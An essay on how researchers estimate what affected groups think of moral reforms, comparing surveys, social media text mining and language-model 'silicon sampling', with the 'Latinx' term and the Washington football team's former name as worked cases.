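# Estimating what affected groups think of moral reforms with language models and text mining

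## What is being estimated and what evidence there is

A moral reform is a change to law, custom or language on moral grounds. People often argue for one on behalf of a particular group, such as women, Deaf people or an ethnic minority. The affected group is the people whose lives the reform would change or in whose name others argue for it. Whether its members want the change is a question of fact, which researchers usually answer with a survey. They can now also search the text that people leave online and in archives, or have a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) fill in a questionnaire as if it were a member of the group. With each method, researchers try to estimate what share of the group supports a stated proposal, opposes it or takes no side.

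### The case of "Latinx"

In Spanish, "Latino" is masculine, "Latina" is feminine, and a mixed group traditionally takes the masculine form. "Latinx" replaces the ending with an x so that the word covers everyone, including people who identify as neither men nor women. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pew poll finds most Latinos haven't heard of 'Latinx'* (2020), its early adopters in the United States included universities, companies, some news media, Hollywood and presidential candidates such as Elizabeth Warren and Julián Castro.

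In December 2019 the Pew Research Center asked 3,030 Hispanic adults about the word "Latinx". *About One-in-Four U.S. Hispanics Have Heard of Latinx* (Noe-Bustamante, Mora and Lopez, 2020) reported that 23% had heard of it and 3% used it to describe themselves. Pew asked again in November 2023, with 5,078 respondents. *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (Noe-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez, 2024) reported that 47% had heard of the word but only 4% had ever used it to describe themselves, which was not a statistically significant change. Among those who had heard of it, the share opposed to using it for the Hispanic or Latino population rose from 65% to 75%, and the share in favour fell from 33% to 23%.

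Those last figures leave out people who had never heard of the word, who were still about half the group in 2023. Multiplying the figures by the share who knew the word shows that supporters rose from about 8% of all Hispanic adults in 2019 to about 11% in 2023, while opponents rose from about 15% to about 35%. So in the same two surveys, support fell among people who knew the word but rose slightly in the group as a whole.

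Members of a group may also be indifferent to a reform. When the polling firm Gallup asked Hispanic adults in the summer of 2021 which term people should generally use, 57% said it did not matter to them. Another 4% chose "Latinx", and a further 3% leaned towards it in a follow-up question. In Gallup's *Controversy Over the Term 'Latinx'*, Frank Newport pointed out that preferring another word is different from disliking this one, and concluded that activists and opinion leaders had driven the dispute from the top down. He also cited a poll of Hispanic voters by the firm Bendixen & Amandi in which 31% said the word bothered or offended them. That is a large minority, but it supports neither the claim that the whole group opposed the word nor the earlier claim that the group wanted it.

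### Why a group's own view counts

John Stuart Mill gave a classic argument for asking affected groups what they think in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wrote that when a class has no part in power, others easily overlook its interests and, when they do look, see them "with very different eyes". Mill doubted that even one leading member of the Parliament of his day saw any merit in the strikers' side of a strike, even though he thought Parliament meant well by working people. Members of an affected group know things that outsiders have to guess at, such as how the present arrangement harms them and what the proposed one would disrupt. Their support or opposition is therefore evidence about a reform's harms and benefits.

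Estimates of what affected groups think are also a check on people who claim to speak for them. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, defines informal political representation as speaking or acting for others without systematic election or selection, and observes that some people become representatives against their will or without knowing it. The philosophers Townsend and Lupin describe cases in which an audience takes someone for a group's spokesperson although neither that person nor the group agrees. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asked whether scholars have any legitimate authority to express the needs and goals of people less privileged than themselves. The same question applies to researchers who publish estimates of what a group wants.

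Spokespeople disagreed about the word "Latinx". Ruben Gallego, a Democratic congressman from Arizona, barred it from official communications and said that Latino politicians used it largely to please rich white progressives, who thought it was the term Latinos use. Domingo García, president of the League of United Latin American Citizens, told its staff to drop the word because there was "very little to no support for its use". *Latino groups want to do away with “Latinx”* (Axios, 2022) reported that some nonbinary and transgender Spanish speakers credited the word with making families rethink gender. An outsider can check such claims against Pew's numbers. García was nearly right about how many people call themselves Latinx, but he understated how many wanted others to use the word. Between a quarter and a third of those who knew it wanted it in general use.

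None of this settles whether a reform is right. Mill claimed only that the workers' view was sometimes as near the truth as their employers', and that it deserved a respectful hearing. People can misjudge what a change would do to them. They may also accept an arrangement because they know of no other, a possibility Mill raised about women in *The Subjection of Women*. And a majority of the group may be judging a reform that mainly benefits a minority within it. CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news outlet, described research by the political scientists Amanda Sahar d'Urso and Marcel Roman on Latino voters who turned away from politicians using "Latinx". The researchers traced the reaction to voters with negative attitudes towards LGBTQ people, and not to a wider dislike of the new word. If they are right, some of the opposition reflects how people feel about the minority the word was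 coined to include. That opposition is still part of the group's opinion, but it is a poor argument against including that minority.

### Asking, reading and simulating

**Asking members.** A survey records how particular people answered a particular wording of a question. The researcher has to infer that people who did not answer think like those who did, that the answers were sincere, and that the question captured the reform in dispute. Even a careful survey depends on the first inference. Pew draws its panels from random samples of home addresses, and 61% of the panel members it approached in 2023 responded. The response rate was 1% when counting everyone who had declined or dropped out at earlier stages of recruitment. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches census figures on age, education, birthplace and other traits, which helps to the extent that people who share those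 traits also share opinions.

Question wording also affects the results. In Gallup's poll, 57% said the choice of term did not matter, but in a Pew survey a year later only 18% had no preference. Gallup's interviewers offered indifference as an option in the question itself, while Pew asked which term people preferred and listed "no preference" among the responses. The questions differ in other ways too, so this difference may not explain the whole gap, but a change of opinion within the year is an unlikely explanation. Despite these weaknesses, a survey of the affected group is still the most direct evidence available, and researchers need one, called a reference survey, to check the other two kinds of evidence.

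**Reading what members wrote.** The researcher observes words that people chose to write for their own purposes and audience. Mill used such evidence in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) to answer the claim that women did not complain about the rule of men. He replied that a growing number had recorded protests ever since they could publish, and that writing was the only publicity society allowed them. This works well as a refutation, because a few hundred protests are enough to show that consent was not universal. Estimating what share of all women objected is much harder. The researcher must infer who the writers were, what stance each text expresses (for, against or neutral towards the proposal) and how the writers differ from the many who wrote nothing.

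The last problem is easy to see on social media. In the Pew Research Center's *Rising share of lawmakers*, 69% of the Latino Democrats then in Congress had used "Latinx" on Facebook or Twitter. Among Hispanic adults on Twitter, 3% had mentioned it in a tweet over eight months, and only a quarter of Hispanic adults were on Twitter. Someone who collected posts by prominent Latinos would have greatly overestimated how common the word was among Hispanic adults. These counts also don't measure approval, since a person can write "Latinx" to mock it.

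A text that raises no objection to a reform is harder to interpret than one that mocks it. Pew's 2019 survey asked people who knew the word "Latinx" to say in their own words what it meant, and 12% volunteered some disagreement or dislike. When Pew asked the same people directly whether the word should describe the Hispanic population, 65% said no. Most opponents had therefore written about the word without mentioning their opposition, which nobody had yet asked about. Writers of ordinary posts and letters usually haven't been asked either, so a researcher cannot count every text without an objection as neutral.

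**Asking a language model to answer as members would.** In what researchers call silicon sampling, a model answers survey questions in the role of many described people, and researchers treat its answers as a sample. They observe only the text the model produces and must infer that it resembles what the group would have answered. Understanding the basis for that inference requires knowing roughly how the model works.

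A language model computes how probable each possible next word is after a given stretch of text (more exactly, each next token, which is a word or a piece of one). *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of simulated answers to surveys on cultural taste, compares the technology to a search engine's autocomplete on a far larger scale. During training, the model predicts the next word in passages from an enormous collection of human writing. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts a very large number of values in the model to make the words that actually came next more probable. To produce text, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the passage and computes again. The user supplies the starting text, called the prompt, which can include a question, an instruction and a description of a person. Developers usually train the model further on sample answers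 and on ratings of its output, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing with, for example, a list of similar questions.

Learning to predict the next word is enough for a model to produce opinions because what people write reflects who they are. People who mention their age, town, religion or party go on to express some views more often than others, and a model that learns these patterns predicts the next word better. A researcher can therefore write a prompt that describes a 67-year-old man in Texas, born in Mexico, who votes Republican, and add Pew's question about whether "Latinx" should describe the Hispanic population. The model continues with an answer that is probable after such a description, and will give reasons in the first person if prompted to. *Tastes without distinction* cites the economist John Horton for the idea that models trained in this way probably contain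 a great deal of latent information about society.

The answer does not show where that information came from. The training text may have included posts by older Mexican-born Republicans. It may also have included other people's remarks about them, some of them stereotypes, or news stories about Pew's own polls, in which case the model is partly repeating an existing survey. The developer's later training can also change the answers. When members of a group have written little of the training text, most of what it contains about them will be by other people.

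### The whole group, a subgroup and one person

The share of a group that holds a view, the share of a subgroup that holds it and the view of one member are different things to estimate, and a method can get one right and another wrong. Among people in Pew's 2023 survey who had heard of the word, 23% thought it should be used. The figure was 29% among women and 18% among men, 28% among Democrats and 13% among Republicans, and 40% among lesbian, gay or bisexual adults and 20% among straight adults. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. The margin of error was 2.0 percentage points for the full sample, 2.7 for women and 3.1 for men. Noe-Bustamante and colleagues gave no figure for people who mainly speak Spanish because too few of them in the sample had heard of the word.

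Suppose someone has to guess each person's answer, knowing only that 23% said yes and 75% said no. Guessing "no" every time is right for 75% of people but puts support for the word at zero. Assigning answers at random in the correct proportions gets the total right but matches only about 62% of individuals (0.23² + 0.75² ≈ 0.62). It also puts support among lesbian, gay and bisexual adults at 23%, when 40% of them said yes in the survey. Even the 40% figure is little help in guessing any one member's answer, since most of the subgroup said no.

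Research on simulated respondents makes the same distinctions. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, scores a model's estimates of national averages separately from its estimates of each person's answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, also require simulated people to hold combinations of opinions that real people hold. Getting the percentage right on every question does not guarantee this.

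To learn whether an affected group wants a reform, a researcher needs to know what share of the whole group wants it, and often what share of the subgroup with most at stake does. Neither requires correct guesses about individuals. But a language model's output doesn't show whether it describes a group or an individual. If a model gives "no" a probability of 70% after a description of a young bilingual woman, that could mean that 70% of such women would say no, or it could reflect the model's uncertainty about what this particular woman would say.

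## Defining the group, the reform and the reference survey

Until 2020, Washington's professional American football team played as the Redskins. Native American organisations had campaigned for years against the name, which they considered a racial slur, and the team's owner had cited polls in its defence. Two national polls, from 2004 and 2016, each found that 90% of Native Americans were not bothered by the name. A survey published in 2020 found that about half were offended. Before collecting any data, the researchers had made different choices about whom to count as Native American, how to reach them, what to ask and which answers to accept. Opinion may also have shifted a little between the 2016 poll and the later survey.

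Anyone who estimates a group's view from social media posts or a language model has to define the group and the reform, and often does so without noticing. These definitions have to come first, because a reference survey can only check an estimate if both describe the same people and the same proposal.

### Three surveys about one name

The 2004 figure came from an election survey. Over almost a year, interviewers telephoned 65,047 adults and asked the 768 who said they were Native American about the team's name: "do you find that name offensive or doesn't it bother you?" The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Most Indians Say Name of Washington "Redskins" Is Acceptable* (2004) reports that 9% found it offensive and 90% said it did not bother them. The Washington Post (2016) asked 504 people the same question, this time calling mobile phones as well as landlines, and got the same two percentages.

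The psychologist Stephanie Fryberg, a member of the Tulalip Tribes, distrusted these results. She and her colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 Native Americans online and asked them to rate their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 7. Woodfork (2020), in *Study*, reported that 49% agreed that the name was offensive, 38% were not bothered and 13% were undecided or indifferent.

| | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2004 | The Washington Post, 2016 | Fryberg and colleagues, 2020 |
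|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 768 | 504 | Over 1,000 |
| Contact | Landline | Landline and mobile | Online |
| Who counted | Self-identified | Self-identified | Self-identified |
| Answers offered | Offensive, or doesn't bother you | Offensive, or doesn't bother you | Seven-point scale |
| Offended | 9% | 9% | 49% |
| Not bothered | 90% | 90% | 38% |
| No opinion or undecided | 1% | 1% | 13% |

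Fryberg gave her own explanation in Washingtonian's *A New Study Contradicts a Washington Post Poll* (2020). She argued that people on the phone tend to give strangers agreeable answers, and that "offended" is a strong thing to admit to when the only alternative is not being bothered. Earlier questions on serious subjects could also have made a team name seem trivial. The Post replied that its poll was still the most recent one based on a random national sample.

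Klugman (2020), in *Native American Attitudes Towards The Name of Some Football Team*, put more weight on who took part. Fryberg's respondents were younger and better educated than the Post's and had reached the survey online. As far as Klugman could tell, Fryberg's team had not weighted the answers to match the population. He suspected the gap would be much smaller if both surveys had sampled in the same way, but wrote that they differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference mattered.

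*Designers of that 2004 Annenberg survey on the Redskins name* (Nunberg, 2015) quotes a memo in which the firm that conducted the 2004 interviews called its data inappropriate for studying Native Americans, partly because so many homes on reservations had no landline. Nunberg had been an expert for people challenging the team's trademark. Yet the Post called mobile phones too, gave extra weight to people living near tribal land, and still found 90%. Missing landlines are therefore unlikely to explain the 2004 result, although only 58 of the Post's respondents lived in areas consisting mostly of tribal land.

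Cultural involvement cannot explain the whole gap either. Fryberg told Washingtonian that about 40% of the people who took least part in Native cultural practices were offended, so even a sample of only such people would have come out far above 9%. A 2019 web survey of 500 self-identified Native Americans found 68% not offended, a result between those of the telephone polls and Fryberg's survey. People may object more readily online than to an interviewer, or those who join online surveys may already be more likely to object.

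The 90% and the 49% can both be accurate records of what people answered. Nine in ten chose "doesn't bother you" when a stranger phoned and offered two choices, while about half objected in a younger and better-educated group that could register a mild objection in private.

### Who belongs

All three surveys relied on respondents to identify themselves as Native American. Only 44% of the Post's respondents were enrolled members of a tribe, and The Nation's *On the Shameful and Skewed 'Redskins' Poll* objected that non-Native Americans often claim the identity with little evidence or cultural connection. A researcher could instead count only legal members, or only people with lived exposure, meaning those who encounter the disputed practice in daily life.

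How the group is defined changes its size considerably. In *Surveying Native Americans*, Foxworth, Ellenwood and Evans (2025) examined a 2021 national survey in which 1,332 people selected "Native American" when they could pick several races. Of these, 916 called it their primary identity and 774 said they had given it on the 2020 census. Some results also changed with the definition. In the widest group, 43% had registered to vote, compared with 37% of those who called Native American their primary identity. The survey did not ask about tribal enrolment. Foxworth and colleagues argue that treating Native Americans purely as a race disregards Native nations' right to decide who their citizens are.

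Legal membership in a tribe made less difference to opinions of the team's name than critics of the polls might have expected. In Fryberg's survey, 52% of people with tribal affiliations were offended by the name, compared with 49% overall. Involvement in Native culture made a much larger difference. University of Michigan's *Native American mascots, names, chants* reports that 67% of people who often took part in tribal or cultural practices were offended.

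A researcher can therefore raise the figure by defining the group by cultural involvement, or lower it by including everyone who claims a Native ancestor. The best protection is to derive the definition from the reform before looking at any opinions, and then to report the result under the other definitions too. A change to tribal law, for example, affects the tribe's citizens. A reform concerning a slur on football shirts affects anyone strangers recognise as Native, enrolled or not. It less clearly affects a person Nunberg describes, who claims to be Native because of a family story about a Cherokee ancestor and has never been insulted with the word.

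The definition also has to suit the other evidence. A social media profile seldom shows more than how its owner identifies, so an estimate based on profiles would describe a different group from a reference survey of enrolled members.

### Which proposal

The three headline figures measure offence at the team's name. They do not measure support for a reform, because nobody had to say whether the team should change its name. Respondents who do not mind the name may still want it changed for the sake of relatives who do, while others may find it offensive but think the campaign is a waste of effort.

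Small changes in what a survey asks about also change the result. In the Post's poll, 9% called the team's name offensive, but 17% said they would be offended if a non-Native person called them a "Redskin", and 21% of those asked said the word was disrespectful of Native Americans in general.

A usable statement of the proposal separates the goal, the means, the timing and the spokespeople, which people confuse in argument. Someone can share the goal of ending demeaning images of Native Americans and still oppose a particular means, such as cancelling the team's trademark. Others may accept the means but want it later. A post that attacks a campaign's leaders may come from someone who agrees with everything they propose.

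*Blackfeet Chief's descendants fight to restore Washington Redskins name and logo* (Stewart, 2026) reported that descendants of the man who inspired the old logo want the name and image back. The team, now the Commanders, added a spear to its helmet logo in November 2026, and *The Commanders' embrace of tradition revives a history of racism* (Reynolds, 2026) described a new fight over the return of parts of the old identity. A Native American could welcome the spear, want the chief's portrait back and reject the name. The 2016 poll asked about a name then in use, so it didn't measure opinion on any of these changes. "The team should bring back the name Redskins" is specific enough for a survey, for labelling posts and for prompting a language model, unlike "Native imagery in sport".

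### Which answers to allow

"Doesn't bother you" covers people who like the name, people who have never thought about it, and people who consider it wrong but have learned to ignore it. Answers to the Post's other questions suggest that many respondents had little interest in the debate. Of those polled, 56% had heard not much or nothing about it, and 54% said the issue was not at all important to them personally. Team owners nevertheless used the 90% as evidence that Native mascots were inoffensive. In a statement quoted in *Washington Post conducts poll on Native views of racist mascot* (2016), the leaders of the Change the Mascot campaign interpreted the same number as a sign of resilience, which they said did not give the league a licence to keep profiting from a slur.

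A survey can prevent much of this argument by offering "I haven't heard of this", "I don't know" and "it doesn't matter to me" as separate answers. People who answer "I don't know" may come to support or oppose the reform once they learn more, but "it doesn't matter to me" is already a view, and it is evidence against claims that the group strongly wants or strongly opposes the reform. Fryberg's scale recorded strength of feeling much better than the telephone question did, but its reported results combine the undecided and the indifferent in one 13% category.

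Some members of the group reject such polling altogether. Amanda Blackhorse, a Diné activist, says in ICT's *Clear data* that polling has no place in questions of human rights, and that the people of concern are those whom mascots have damaged, whether or not other Native Americans agree. This is a fair objection to letting the majority view settle the question. Even a small minority can be many people, since the 2020 census counted more than 6.6 million people as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or in combination with another race, and 9% of them would be about 600,000. But the share who object still matters, because campaigners and team owners both make claims about it.

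### Wants shaped by limited options

People sometimes stop wanting what they do not expect to get. Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences, and they are a reason to be cautious about even a perfectly conducted survey. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in a part of southern India without a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme arrived to raise awareness, they had apparently felt no anger about their situation, because they knew no other, so a survey at that point would have recorded them as content.

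The argument for discounting such an answer is that the person has had little to compare the arrangement with, so her answer is poor evidence of whether it harms her, which is the main reason for asking. Nussbaum proposed judging arrangements by what people are able to do and be under them, such as living in good health or taking part in politics, and gave people's informed desires a supporting role. The argument for discounting answers applies to endorsements as well as refusals. A group may back a weak reform because its members have given up on a better one.

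But outsiders can use this argument to overrule anybody. If they treat a "yes" as the group's real view and a "no" as a symptom of oppression, no survey result could count against the reform. Serene Khader narrowed the idea in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). On her account, a preference is suspect when it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that hinder flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. She denied that people with such preferences are generally incapable of choosing for themselves. A woman who defers to an unfair rule at home may be making a sensible trade for income or safety, in which case she needs better options more than persuasion. Khader recommends deliberating with the person who holds a suspect preference.

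Khader's position is the better guide for survey work because it lets a researcher test the suspicion. If limited options are suppressing objections, members of the group with more options should object more. The 2004 poll weakly fits that pattern. In it, 13% of college graduates found the name offensive, compared to 6% of people with no more than a high school education. But education might equally have acquainted people with the campaign's arguments, and the great majority of graduates still said the name did not bother them. A researcher can also describe a realistic alternative to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers with the other half's. Whatever the result, the report should include the unadjusted answers beside any discounted figure, and researchers should apply the same test to supporters and opponents.

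Preference falsification is a different problem, in which people know what they want but hide it. Researchers study it with indirect techniques such as list experiments, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with.

### How precise a small survey can be

Chance alone makes a sample differ from the group it came from. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the usual margin of error is

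1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In about 19 samples out of 20, the sample's figure will differ from the true figure by no more than the margin of error. The margin is widest when opinion divides evenly (p = 0.5). In that case, 200 interviews give 1.96 × √(0.25/200) = 0.069, or about ±7 percentage points, and 1,000 interviews give about ±3. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. Margins are wider for subgroups. With 100 women and 100 men, each group's figure has a margin of about 10 points, and the difference between the two figures has a margin of about 14.

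The number of respondents limits what a reference survey can check. If 200 members of a group answer and 40% support a reform, the survey is compatible with model estimates of both 35% and 45%. Researchers can combine a small survey with model output to get a more precise estimate, but the survey still has to be sound.

Weighting widens the margin further because some people's answers count for more than others'. Survey firms measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which was 1.65 for the Post's poll. Dividing its 504 respondents by 1.65 gives about 305, so the poll was roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 305 people. The formula then gives a margin of ±5.6 points, close to the ±5.5 that the Post published. Annenberg's margin of ±2 points for its 768 respondents is about right, ignoring weighting, for a question that 90% answered the same way. For an even split, it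 would have been ±3.5 points.

None of this accounts for people the survey could not have reached. Annenberg reported a margin of error of ±2 points for a result that its own survey firm later said nobody should use to describe Native Americans.

### Finding members of a small group

Only 1.2% of the adults in Annenberg's survey said they were Native American, so it took almost a year to find 768 of them. Screening a large random sample gives every member with a phone some chance of inclusion, but it is slow and expensive. Calling areas where many members live costs less but misses those who have moved away. A membership roll makes sampling simple but covers only legal members. Many researchers therefore use quotas, recruiting whoever is available until they have enough people of each kind. Even after weighting, a quota sample does not represent the group in the way a random one does. The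 survey that Foxworth and colleagues examined used quotas because the pandemic had ruled out in-person recruitment.

The Post interviewed only in English and Spanish, so it could not include anyone who speaks only a Native language. Community organisations can help with translation and wording, and they may notice that a question does not address the actual dispute. On tribal land their involvement may be required, since many Native nations govern research there and run their own ethics boards.

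### False members and machine-written answers

The cheapest source of respondents is an online opt-in panel, which anyone can join to earn small rewards. Some respondents are bogus, meaning that they answer at random or say whatever will get them into more surveys. In November 2024 the Pew Research Center tested ways of catching them among 11,114 opt-in respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reported that 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station and 6% to use a social network that Pew had invented. Altogether 18% answered "yes" to at least one of four trap questions. People who said they were Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely to do so than non-Hispanic white respondents, probably because many had lied about being Hispanic. Researchers want Hispanic and young respondents, so people who claim to be either get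 into more surveys.

Bogus respondents distort estimates for small groups the most. Suppose a group makes up 2% of adults, and 50 of the 1,000 people in an opt-in sample are bogus respondents. The 950 honest respondents include 19 real members. If half of the bogus respondents claim to belong to the group, they add 25 false members. If 20% of the real members and all the false members say they support a reform, measured support in the group will be about 65%.

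Trap questions help identify bogus respondents. Before any screening, 13% of Pew's self-described Hispanic respondents said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, and afterwards no more than 2% did. Checking names and addresses against voter records made the sample worse, because it discarded many honest people who had declined to identify themselves and kept some bogus ones who had supplied usable details. A group with reasons to fear exposure would presumably lose even more of its honest members that way. Surveys can also detect people who agree with everything by including statements that point in opposite directions. Fryberg's respondents, for example, had to rate whether "redskin" was respectful as well as whether it was offensive.

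Language models make false answers harder to spot. Pew also asked respondents an open question about what politicians should know about their situation, and classed 1% of the replies as probably written by AI. These were easy to detect, with some opening with phrases like "As an AI", and Mercer noted that subtler ones may have been missed. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to how many respondents use AI to write their replies now.

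If enough respondents have a chatbot fill in the reference survey, a researcher who tests a simulated version of the group against it is partly comparing one language model with another, so close agreement proves very little. Recruiting at random from addresses or a membership roll keeps out nearly all the outsiders who sign up for rewards, but members can still paste in a chatbot's answers. This is a reason to conduct at least some of the interviews in person.

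## Collecting posts and establishing who wrote them

In 2019 a racist photo of the governor of Virginia surfaced online. Social media users condemned him almost unanimously, and leading politicians demanded that he resign. But a poll found that Black Virginians in particular leaned towards keeping him in office. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) cite this case in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* as an example of how posts can misrepresent opinion. An estimate of Black Virginians' views based on posts about the governor would probably have been wrong.

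A survey researcher decides whom to ask, but a researcher who collects posts gets only those members of the affected group who happened to write something a search could find. The search also returns posts by many people outside the group.

### Who drops out on the way

For a group member's view to enter a collection of posts, that person must be online, use the platform, and post about the reform there in words that match the search. The post must then pass the filters that remove spam and text in other languages.

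About 74% of the world's population used the internet in 2025, according to International Telecommunication Union figures in Odendaal (2026), *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*. The figure was 94% in high-income countries but 23% in low-income ones. A study of posts about marriage law in a low-income country therefore leaves out about three quarters of the population, who are probably poorer and more rural than internet users.

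Social media platforms attract different groups of people. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared two national surveys of American citizens. X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit, a site of topical forums, had the best-educated users and more men than women, while women were over-represented on Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. The share of people using no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over, and by about 7 among those under 30. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* found growing use of WhatsApp, where most conversations are private and researchers cannot search them.

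Most social media users post little. The Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults on TikTok had never posted a video, and that the most active quarter had made 98% of the group's public videos. An earlier Pew study, described in The Star's *On Twitter, a minority of users are responsible for the majority* (2021), found that a quarter of American Twitter users wrote 97% of the tweets. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of concentration as a general feature of social media.

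Fewer still write about public affairs. In a June 2025 poll, Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media*, 8% of adults said they often discussed politics there and 33% said they occasionally did. Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, found that roughly a quarter of Americans in every age group publicly post or comment about news. They also classed 31% of adults as taking little part in public life of any kind. Only 7% of this group had liked or saved a news post in the past week, and about half had no more than a high school education.

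In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) measured several of these losses in one set of people. They studied 15,160 valid Twitter accounts whose owners had answered a survey during the Covid-19 pandemic. Just over half of the accounts (7,943) had ever sent a tweet. Only 1,338 (about 9%) had tweeted about vaccines, and 3,323 (22%) about Donald Trump. Few moral reforms attract as much attention as either subject did in 2020, so the share who post about a reform is likely to be smaller.

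### Silence that depends on the opinion

Posts misrepresent the proportions of supporters and opponents if one side stays silent more often than the other. Zhao and colleagues tested for this using 439 survey responses from members of twelve political forums on Reddit. People who believed that most of the forum disagreed with them said they would stay silent 72.1% of the time, and they were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. In r/politics, a large forum, 74.4% of the shared links had a liberal slant, while 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal.

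The effect on an estimate is easy to calculate. If a share s of the group supports a reform, and supporters and opponents post at rates a and b, then supporters make up

sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

of the people who post. Suppose 40% of the group supports the reform and supporters are half as likely to post as opponents. Supporters will then be 25% of the authors, since 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) = 0.25. The error goes the other way on a forum where supporters dominate, because there the opponents feel outnumbered, even if they are most of the group. Reweighting the authors by age or education does not correct a gap that depends on the opinion itself.

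Getting quiet people to comment is also hard. In an experiment described in the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, researchers paid participants $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment. More people took part, but the most active users still dominated almost as much as before.

### What searches and filters lose

A search term can over-represent one side of a debate. Many Native Americans who objected to the name of Washington's football team refused to spell it out and wrote "the R-word" instead. A search for "Redskins" would have missed their posts while collecting huge numbers of fans' posts about football. A search for "Latinx" misses Spanish speakers who complain about "lenguaje inclusivo" (inclusive language) in general. Deaf people who post videos in sign language may write no searchable words.

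Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, give unusually full figures for their study of Reddit users' attitudes to data centres. They searched the whole site for six phrases and found 966 posts. They then found another 291 in four forums named after the same phrases, so the first search had missed at least 23% of the combined 1,257. Filtering reduced the total to 798. The filters removed posts about video games, but also short posts that had attracted little attention and every post without a comment.

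Zhao and colleagues found that people were less likely to upvote posts expressing views they thought were in the minority, so removing unpopular posts can remove dissent that remained after every earlier step. Language filters introduce another bias. In 2016 Blodgett, Green and O'Connor showed that language-identification software mistook tweets in African American English for a foreign language more often than it did tweets in the style of white users. The software may also misidentify posts that mix two languages in a sentence.

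A researcher can measure these losses by reading everything a few hundred known members posted in a given month, marking the posts about the reform, and counting how many of them the search and filters kept. The researcher should count posts by supporters and opponents separately.

### Deciding whether an author belongs to the group

**Self-description.** The simplest method is to look for people who call themselves Deaf, Diné or Latina in their profile or posts. This respects how people identify, but it finds few of them. Pew reported that the typical American TikTok user had left their bio blank. People who announce an identity there probably care about it more than others, and Fryberg's survey of Native Americans found that the most culturally involved were the most likely to take offence. Automatic matching also makes mistakes, such as classifying a "proud mum of a Deaf son" as Deaf.

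**Membership of a forum.** A forum for Deaf people contains more discussion of their lives than a general search would find, but it also attracts parents, interpreters and students of sign language. Its rules also influence what members write. Zhao and colleagues found that people were less willing to share minority opinions in forums with stricter moderation, and more willing in forums they perceived as diverse. Members of a closed group write for one another, so a researcher who joins without telling them why and copies their posts breaks their trust, even if the platform permits it.

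Software can guess someone's ethnicity from their surname, or their membership of a group from the accounts they follow or the way they write. This makes it possible to include people who never say which group they belong to. But surnames don't indicate whether someone is deaf, and they often change on marriage. Methods based on dialect miss members who write in the standard language, who may well be better educated, and include outsiders who have picked up the group's expressions.

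Wrongly identified authors, like bogus survey respondents, distort estimates for small groups the most. Suppose a group makes up 2% of 10,000 users, and a program flags 90% of its members and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 180 members and 490 outsiders, so only about 27% of the flagged accounts will belong to the group.

**Accounts volunteered in a survey.** Joseph and colleagues asked respondents for their Twitter usernames at the end of a survey, and 14% gave one. With this method, researchers have each author's own description of who they are, their consent, and their answers to other questions. Some people give a false username, so the team discarded usernames that were just common first names, accounts with more than 100,000 followers, and any account that several respondents had claimed. This is the most reliable of the four methods, but it requires a very large survey. At the same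 rates, 1,000 Deaf respondents would supply about 140 accounts. About 73 of those would have ever tweeted, and about 12 would have tweeted about a subject as prominent as vaccines. Volunteers may also be more open about their opinions than other members of the group.

A sensible compromise is to collect posts by one of the cheaper methods and use volunteered accounts to measure its errors. If the program recognises only half of the volunteers who said in the survey that they were members of the group, the researcher knows how many it misses and can see what kinds of people they are.

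### Protecting the authors

All four methods can expose people. A gay man who writes under a pseudonym in a country that punishes homosexuality may have mentioned his town, job and school in different posts, and a file that combines them could identify him to the police or his family. Inference is the most dangerous method because it labels people who have disclosed nothing, and a wrong label can do as much harm as a correct one. In 2009 Jernigan and Mistree reported that they could predict which men on Facebook were gay from the proportion of their friends who were openly gay.

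European Union law prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. One exception covers facts that people have clearly made public themselves, which might include what someone states in a profile but would not include a guess based on their surname. Accounts volunteered by survey respondents carry a different risk, because they link a public username to confidential answers.

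Joseph and colleagues labelled the tweets themselves instead of sending them to paid online workers. They published paraphrases, because anyone can find the author of an exact quotation with a search engine, and kept the survey data private. Where exposure could lead to prison or violence, a researcher should avoid making a list of individual members and use totals for the forum instead. These are less precise, but nobody can use them to find a particular person.

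### Posts from outside the group

Advocacy organisations post often and write in the group's name. Native American organisations campaigned on both sides of the dispute over the name of Washington's football team. Change the Mascot opposed the old name, and the Native American Guardians Association wanted it back. Counting their accounts as ordinary members measures how well each side organises. Allies also use campaign hashtags and phrases, usually without claiming to belong to the group.

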